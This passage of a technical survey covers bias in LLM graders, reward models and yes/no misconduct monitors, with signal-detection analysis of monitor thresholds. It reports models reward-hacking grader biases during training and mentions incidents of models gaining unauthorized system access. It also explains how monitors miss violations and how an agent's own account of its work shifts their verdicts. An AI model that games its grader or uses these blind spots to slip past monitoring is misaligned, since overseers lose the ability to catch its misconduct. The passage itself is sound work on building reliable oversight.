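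Ferrara and colleagues add a bias term for the feature to DPO, which removed 81 to 95% of the shift, but the developer has to name the feature in advance. The developer also can't tell from the labels whether the feature makes answers better or all the annotators share a bias toward it, because the votes would be the same either way, and so has to decide how common the feature should be. When the annotators are models, human labels can serve as an outside reference. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses human labels to correct AI labels, and reports better results than from simply mixing the two.

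### Twelve biases in judges and reward models

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench to test how easily irrelevant features mislead a grader. They began with pairs of answers that people had compared. For seven biases, including those toward length, confident wording and attractive formatting, a model rewrote both answers so that the worse one had the feature and the better one did not. For gender and race, they put a statement such as "I am a woman" before the better answer. For the other three biases, they changed the order of the answers, claimed that most people preferred the worse one, or inserted a phrase between them that made the second look like a correction of the first. Another model removed rewritten pairs where the originally better answer was no longer better, which left 291 to 500 pairs per bias.

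The main measure is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong. The table shows eight of the 18 graders. Reward models score one answer at a time, so they took only the nine tests that change the answers themselves.

| Grader | Type | Accuracy before (%) | Correct verdicts lost (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text | 83.9 | 10.2 | −2.1 |
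| o4-mini | Text | 83.8 | 12.3 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 75.8 | 22.2 | −10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Text | 69.1 | 35.2 | −21.5 |
| Prometheus 7B | Text, tuned as a judge | 66.1 | 42.4 | −20.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | Reward model | 83.0 | 11.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct RM | Reward model | 83.1 | 23.3 | −14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base RM | Reward model | 79.3 | 26.6 | −15.2 |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show how vulnerable a grader is. The Skywork and Llama Instruct models were equally accurate at first, but after the changes Llama Instruct's accuracy fell by 14 points and Skywork's hardly fell. The share of lost verdicts also overstates the bias of the best graders. Skywork lost 288 correct verdicts but gained 243, so most of its verdict changes had no consistent direction.

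The reward models' scores give a finer measure of the effect. The average gap between the better and the worse answer shrank for all seven models, by 7 to 45%. Attractive formatting reversed between 20% and 50% of their correct verdicts, and the statements about race reversed between 18% and 55%. Zhou and colleagues interpret the result for race as discrimination. But a personal statement is an odd way to begin a chatbot's answer, and a neutral but equally irrelevant opening might also have lowered the score. The position test moves the better answer from first to second place, so it doesn't detect graders that favour the second.

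Zhou and colleagues also trained graders to resist these biases. GPT-4o wrote more wrong answers that had the features, and a check removed any that were better than the preferred answer. Judges that write text learned first from examples of GPT-4o's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct verdict. Reward models learned to score the preferred answer above the ordinary wrong answer and the biased ones together. The table compares this training with training on ordinary preference data.

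| Grader | Training | Accuracy, original pairs (%) | Accuracy, altered pairs (%) | Correct verdicts lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, text | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, text | Against bias | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Against bias | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
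| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Against bias | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

Training against bias lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1.0 to 2.6 points. The three graders' scores on JudgeBench fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points, though the reward models did slightly better on three other benchmarks. Adding more biased examples lowered the text-writing judge's results further.

All three graders also became more accurate on the altered pairs than on the original ones. A grader that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. These graders have probably learned to penalise the features, since the added answers that displayed them were always wrong. A model trained with such a grader might learn to avoid confident wording or citations even when they are appropriate. Zhou and colleagues tested the graders only as judges, so their results don't show whether this happens.

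### A lean toward "correct" during training

Gupta and Joshi report that language models used as graders usually err by accepting too many answers. On a set of mathematics problems, one grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. One exception was a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

The direction of the errors can matter even when J is the same. In one code-generation study in the survey, two sets of random errors both had a J of 0.3, but the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances. It scored 20.8 without errors.

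In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of errors that are not random. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems and deliberately added faults to a perfect grader. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Accepting any answer that contained a particular word was far more damaging. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect grader, 64.3% when it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and only 0.6% when the word was "python". The model mostly kept reasoning correctly when it learned to add "Certainly", but with "python" it wrote code and made up the output.

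Another fault is closer to a constant offset. The grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number, much as a lenient threshold lets through near misses first. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer passed, and learning stalled because almost all rewards were the same. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right number did more harm, even though the grader made fewer errors at the start. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome.

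Using the perfect grader at every tenth step largely prevented the stall, but Egashira and colleagues had to use it at every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases, the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers.

Models trained with language-model graders also learn to exploit the graders' biases, although planted faults are easier to exploit than some natural ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, models exploited six of eight biases planted in a judge, after 68 to 478 training steps. In another, on medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet rose from 39% to 65% with a weak grader, but there was no such trend with a strong grader. Some graders have also passed empty answers, which models then learned to produce.

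### A lean toward a position during training

Position bias can affect the reward when a grader compares two answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order of the answers lowered one reward model's accuracy on an instruction-following test from 75.8% to 29.6%. The paper's method randomises the order when collecting rewards, which prevents a model from gaining by always appearing in the favoured position but leaves noise in the rewards.

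Other developers train the grader to ignore the order. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) puts both orders of each pair in the same training batch and penalises inconsistent verdicts. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a grader for creative writing, starting from examples by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. It keeps only the pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders. During reinforcement learning, it also gives less weight to correct verdicts for whichever position the grader is favouring. If 60% of the verdicts in a batch favour the first text, a correct verdict for the first text has a weight of 0.8 and a correct verdict for the second has a weight of 1.2.

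Jia and colleagues then used the grader to train a writing model. The grader compared each text with another from the same group, and the reward was +1 or −1. Unlike GRPO, their method doesn't subtract the group average, so if the text being scored always came first, a bias toward the first position could make most rewards positive. The resulting model improved steadily and resisted reward hacking better than one trained with an ordinary reward model. But the two training methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting for position.

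## Monitors that answer yes or no about rare misconduct

A monitor typically reads a transcript of another model's work and answers a question such as "Does this transcript show a violation?" Swapping the two answers a judge compares exposes its position bias, but a monitor reads only one transcript, and the correct answer is nearly always "no", so its bias toward either answer is easy to overlook. A small bias toward "yes" can produce more false alarms than people can check, while a bias toward "no" lets violations pass unreviewed.

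In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a monitor for its own employees' use of Claude Code, a coding agent. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the agent's code edits and commands, looks for misaligned actions, and flags about 10,000 cases a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removes common kinds of false alarm and summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

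In a pilot test, the first monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, and all or nearly all of the attacks in three smaller sets. Anthropic did not include the Sonnet filter in the test, so the whole pipeline may catch fewer. A monitor that always answered "yes" would catch 100% of attacks, so it is impossible to tell from these detection rates alone whether the monitor is biased toward "yes". *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, measures both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless transcripts that a monitor flags.

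### "Yes" in some tests, "no" in others

In 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked several models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, and concluded that the models were biased toward "yes". *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) disputes this. When the models received the same prompt as the human participants, the bias disappeared in all of them except davinci2, an older OpenAI model. The original bias therefore depended on the prompt as well as the models.

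The wording of a claim can reverse a model's lean toward one answer. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) reports that models leaned toward "Yes" on ordinary logic questions and slightly less strongly toward "Yes" on claims that something is possible. They leaned toward "No" on claims that something is necessarily true.

Most evidence from moral and opinion questions shows a bias toward "no". Cheung and colleagues (2025) posed moral dilemmas in opposite wordings and found that most models preferred "no", so a model could reject an action under one wording and reject its opposite under the other. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the reverse in five models. In English, replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" raised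 the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models supported 74.5% of value statements when giving ratings but 60.7% when they had to answer "yes" or "no".

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, tested eight recent models in six languages on up to 105 short moral stories. They asked two opposite questions about each story, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" All 48 combinations of model and language leaned toward "no". On average, the share of answers implying that the act was wrong was about 22 percentage points lower when the question used the word "wrong" than when it used "right". The size of the lean depended mainly on the combination of model and language rather than on either alone. Negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" reversed the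 measured direction in 19 of the 48 combinations.

### Three leans in one answer

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for these differences. A model can be separately biased for or against the word "yes" itself, the option named first (usually "yes"), and the answer that affirms what the question proposes. These biases can add up or cancel.

Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on moral dilemmas with two possible courses of action. The basic measure is how much more often a model endorses a course of action when "yes" means endorsing it than when "no" does. Huang measured this gap once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. Half the sum of the two gaps gives the model's lean toward "yes", and half the difference gives its lean toward the answer printed first.

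For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the gap was −91 percentage points with "yes" first, and the published components imply −49 with "no" first. Half the sum of these gaps is −70, which indicates a strong preference for the word "no", and half their difference is −21, which indicates a preference for the option printed last. Huang measured the lean toward affirming by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varying which label affirmed the question. The table shows three of the 23 configurations, in percentage points.

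| Model | Gap with "yes" first | Lean toward "yes" as a word | Lean toward the first option | Lean toward affirming, with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −91 | −70 | −21 | +4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −74 | −40 | −33 | +3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −8 | −3 | −5 | +42 |

The figures for the two Claude models are based on incomplete data because the software could not decode some of their replies. GPT-5.6 Luna looks almost unbiased with "yes" and "no", perhaps because a bias against the word "yes" cancels its tendency to affirm. Switching a Luna monitor from "yes" and "no" to A and B could introduce a bias toward "violation", even if the developer made the change to remove a word bias.

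A monitor biased towards the word "no" itself will miss violations when asked "Does this transcript show a violation?" and raise false alarms when asked "Is this transcript free of violations?" Asking both questions and averaging the resulting probabilities of a violation would largely cancel this bias, provided that the monitor treats the two questions as opposites.

Reasoning changed these biases but didn't reliably remove them. It brought Sonnet 4.5's gap 70 points closer to zero, and Luna's bias toward affirming fell from 42 to 22 points as its reasoning effort increased. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the preference for a position, but the preference for a word remained.

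Huang also fitted a curve that separates a model's judgment from the effect of the question's form:

log-odds of endorsing a course = (θ ± m) / s

Here θ is the model's view of the two courses, which Huang estimated from numerical ratings. The form of the question adds or subtracts m, and s determines how sharply the answer changes as θ moves away from zero. This is equivalent to evidence plus offset, with θ/s as the evidence and ±m/s as the offset. The question's form affects the answer most when θ is close to zero. A monitor tested only on blatant violations and clearly harmless transcripts could therefore seem unbiased even if a large offset affects its answers in unclear cases.

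Removing the fixed answers is another option. Huang had the models state their decisions in ordinary sentences, which judges from two model families then classified. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. A monitor using this method would write a finding first, and a second model would turn it into a verdict. However, both Huang's experiment and the multilingual one used moral stories, so neither shows which way a monitor of coding agents would lean.

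### Measuring the offset with labelled questions

RBCorr, the correction by Bhatt and Ivanova, works like batch calibration but averages the log-probabilities over labelled questions, with an equal number for each correct answer. Suppose that over 100 questions, 50 with the correct answer "Yes" and 50 with "No", the average log-probability is −1.6 for "Yes" and −0.5 for "No". The difference, −1.1, is the estimated offset, and its negative sign means the model leans toward "No". If the model gives 37% to "Yes" and 63% to "No" on a new question, the log-odds are −0.53. Subtracting the offset gives +0.57, so the verdict changes from "No" to "Yes".

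Using equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" questions is meant to make their evidence cancel. It cancels exactly only if "Yes" questions favor "Yes", on average, as strongly as "No" questions favor "No". If the averages were +2 and −1, the estimated offset would still include half a point of evidence for "Yes".

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on Bhatt and Ivanova's four sets of yes/no questions when the prompt includes two worked examples. ARITH covers arithmetic, bAbI covers short stories, COMPS covers the properties of things, and EWoK covers everyday situations. The last three columns give the change in percentage points.

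| Dataset | Version | Uncorrected accuracy (%) | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARITH | Base | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| ARITH | Tuned | 78.8 | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| bAbI | Base | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| bAbI | Tuned | 86.6 | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| COMPS | Base | 79.0 | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
| COMPS | Tuned | 86.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
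| EWoK | Base | 65.9 | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| EWoK | Tuned | 75.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The base model improved a lot, but the tuned version, which is closer to what a developer would use as a monitor, gained at most 5.8 points. RBCorr was only slightly better than batch calibration, though the test sets were balanced, which favors batch calibration. Using more than 100 calibration questions helped little.

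Bhatt and Ivanova then tested whether a correction measured in one setting worked in another. They changed only the model (within the same family), only the dataset (within the same type) or only the prompt format. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction achieved by a correction measured in the new setting.

| What changed | Transfers tested | Successful (%) | Average change in accuracy (points) |
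|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9 | +1.3 |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4 | −0.1 |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10.4 | 0.0 |

The success rates may be too pessimistic, because when a setting's own correction gains almost nothing, whether a transferred correction preserves 80% of that gain is largely a matter of chance. The average changes in accuracy don't have this problem, but they are also close to zero. Corrections from another model or prompt format increased bias on average. An offset measured for one monitor is therefore unreliable after the developer changes the model or rewrites the prompt.

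### The same skill with a different threshold

Signal detection theory separates an observer's ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to answer "yes". Suppose a monitor scores each transcript and flags those that score above 0. Scores for harmless transcripts are normally distributed around −1 and scores for violating ones around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The monitor then catches 84% of violations and flags 16% of harmless transcripts.

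Adding an offset of −0.5 to every score moves the centres to −1.5 and +0.5, so the monitor catches 69% of violations and flags 7% of harmless transcripts. Moving the threshold to −0.5 would restore the original rates.

In typed decision models, AUROC measured how well confidence separated right from wrong answers. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless transcript. A random ranking would give an AUROC of 0.5. In the example, the violation's score exceeds the harmless transcript's by 2 on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of √2, so AUROC is 0.92. The offset moves both scores equally, so AUROC stays at 0.92 even though the monitor misses nearly twice as many violations as before.

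If a monitor returns only "yes" or "no", one can still estimate its sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) from labelled transcripts:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Before the shift, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and c is 0. After the shift, d′ is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 and c is 0.5. The monitor's sensitivity, d′, has not changed, and c equals the size of the shift toward "no". These formulas assume two normal curves with equal spread.

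An offset that varies between transcripts does more damage. Suppose that half of the transcripts of each kind have an offset of +1 and half have −1, perhaps because they are in different languages. Comparing a random violation with a random harmless transcript gives three cases:

- In half of the comparisons, the offsets are equal, and the violation scores higher 92% of the time.
- In a quarter, the violation has +1 and the harmless transcript −1, and the violation scores higher 99.8% of the time.
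- In a quarter, the offsets are the other way round. Both scores then have the same average, so the ranking is random.

The overall AUROC is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.84. At a threshold of 0, the monitor catches 74% of violations and flags 26% of harmless transcripts. This gives a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0, so an analyst who looked only at the totals would conclude that the monitor was worse at telling violations from harmless transcripts and had no bias. No single threshold can fix this, but if the software knows each transcript's language, separate thresholds of +1 and −1 restore the original 84% detection rate and 16% false-alarm rate.

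### Overseers that become more suspicious

In a September 2026 experiment, an irrelevant part of the input shifted the criterion in this way. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customers' requirements. Half of the recommendations were correct, and half broke exactly one requirement. When a recommendation broke a requirement, the checkers always saw a review that revealed it. The researchers varied only the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation. The table shows the average results when the reviews did not name the restaurant.

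| Account of the assistant's work | Flawed work rejected (%) | Correct work rejected (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99 | 50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Check of every requirement | 100 | 60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, plus an explicit claim to have verified the broken requirement | 100 | 60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The checkers rejected more correct work when the accounts were more thorough. The effect varied widely between models. False alarms rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next 80B, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Claude Opus models. Adding the restaurant's name to each review greatly reduced the false alarms, but they still rose with the detail of the account in all three open models.

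Chen and colleagues conclude that the checkers' sensitivity stayed the same and only their criterion moved. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the evidence about sensitivity is weaker. When a checker rejects every flawed item, the z-score of its hit rate is infinite, so the researchers apply a standard correction that depends on the number of trials. With about 285 judgments per cell, the correction changes a 100% hit rate to 99.8%. Ten times as many judgments with the same results would have raised d′ from about 2.7 to 3.3. The flaws were also too obvious to test whether a convincing account could hide a subtle one.

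Agents often describe their own checking as they work, so a monitor's offset could depend on how much of that description a transcript contains. The monitor's reported confidence would not always reveal the offset. Qwen3-Next's reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

### One violation in a thousand

Half of the items in that experiment were flawed, whereas real misconduct may be very rare. Suppose the monitor from the earlier example reads a million transcripts, of which 1,000 contain violations. The first two rows use a threshold of 0, and the other three use a threshold of 1.33, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1% when there is no offset.

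| Threshold and offset | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no offset | 841 | 158,500 | 0.5 |
| 0, offset of −0.5 | 691 | 66,700 | 1.0 |
| 1.33, no offset | 372 | 9,990 | 3.6 |
| 1.33, offset of +0.5 | 569 | 33,900 | 1.7 |
| 1.33, offset of −0.5 | 204 | 2,350 | 8.0 |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than 96% of alarms are still false, and the monitor misses most violations despite an AUROC of 0.92. A later offset of +0.5 more than triples the number of false alarms. Reviewers would easily notice this increase because they would suddenly have far more to read.

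An offset of −0.5 is harder to notice. The monitor catches 204 violations instead of 372, but it seems to have improved because reviewers get a quarter as many alarms and a larger share of them are real. An operator can detect the drop only by testing the monitor on known violations or having people read some of the transcripts it did not flag.

A plain "yes" is also ambiguous when violations are very rare. If the monitor said "yes" only when a violation was more likely than not, it would need a score of at least 3.45 in this example. It would then catch about 7 of the 1,000 violations and raise about 4 false alarms. An operator who wants to catch more has to flag transcripts that are probably harmless, so some lean toward "yes" is deliberate. With a graded score, the operator can set the threshold explicitly, rather than leaving it to depend on the monitor's wording and training.

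The harm from a lean therefore depends on the base rate. Chen and colleagues calculate that adding the detailed account reduces missed errors from 1.4% to 0% and raises false alarms from 39% to 60%. If half of the items are flawed, adding the account is worthwhile when a missed error is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one item in 1,000 is flawed and the error rates are the same, a missed error would have to be about 15,000 times as bad.

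Anthropic faced an even lower rate in 2026 when it searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. If the second stage had wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read.

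Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. A monitor that raises many false alarms could make this mistake more common, because reviewers learn to expect alarms to be false.

### Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

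An operator who has the monitor's scores can choose a threshold using only harmless transcripts, which are much easier to find than violations. To get a false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator scores a sample of harmless transcripts and sets the threshold so that 1% of their scores exceed it. If all the scores contain the same offset, the threshold shifts by the same amount, so the operator doesn't need to estimate the offset separately.

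*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses a version of this procedure. It compares language models that score harmfulness from 0 to 100 with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Each transcript is divided into chunks, and a reference threshold is subtracted from each chunk's score. Users' requests and the model's replies have separate thresholds to allow for different offsets. The highest resulting value becomes the transcript's score. The researchers then use harmless transcripts to choose a common adjustment that gives the desired false-alarm rate.

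Because the method uses the highest value, long transcripts have more chances to cross the threshold. If each harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of crossing it, the false alarm rate would be 10% for transcripts of 10 chunks and 39% for transcripts of 50. Calibrating on whole transcripts accounts for this only while their typical length stays the same.

Whole-number scores also make it hard to set a threshold precisely. If many transcripts have the same score, the threshold has to include all of them or none, so the operator can't use the whole false-alarm allowance. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the language model Kimi K3 flagged 23 of 3,846 harmless transcripts, although 1% would have allowed 38. A monitor that writes only "yes" or "no" is the extreme case, because all its "yes" answers are tied and the operator has no threshold to move.

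A good AUROC does not guarantee a useful threshold. In the constructed example, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to 84% detection at a 16% false-alarm rate, but only 64% at 5% and 37% at 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar problem with real monitors that read a model's internal activity. On one dataset, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of its targets at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. On another, a simple threshold set for 10% false alarms produced 11.4% in use. Thresholds with a safety margin were more conservative. One designed for at most 5% false alarms produced 2.1% on 762 new requests and caught 71% of the targets.

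These thresholds remain valid only while the offset stays the same. Bhatt and Ivanova's transfer results suggest that it may change with a new model or prompt format, and Huang and colleagues found that the lean toward "no" differed between languages within the same model. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models in 168,000 trials and found that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, altered both their sensitivity and their criterion. An operator should therefore score the same labelled transcripts again after changing the model, prompt format or temperature, and set a new threshold for each language.

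When violations are rare, nearly all alarms come from harmless transcripts. A rise in the share of flagged transcripts from 1% to 3.4% can therefore be an early warning that either the monitor's offset or the traffic has probably changed. The operator could also regularly reset the threshold to flag the top 1% of recent scores. Unlike batch calibration, this does not assume that the two classes are equally common. However, it would still flag only about 1% of transcripts if misconduct really increased, so more violations could go unflagged.
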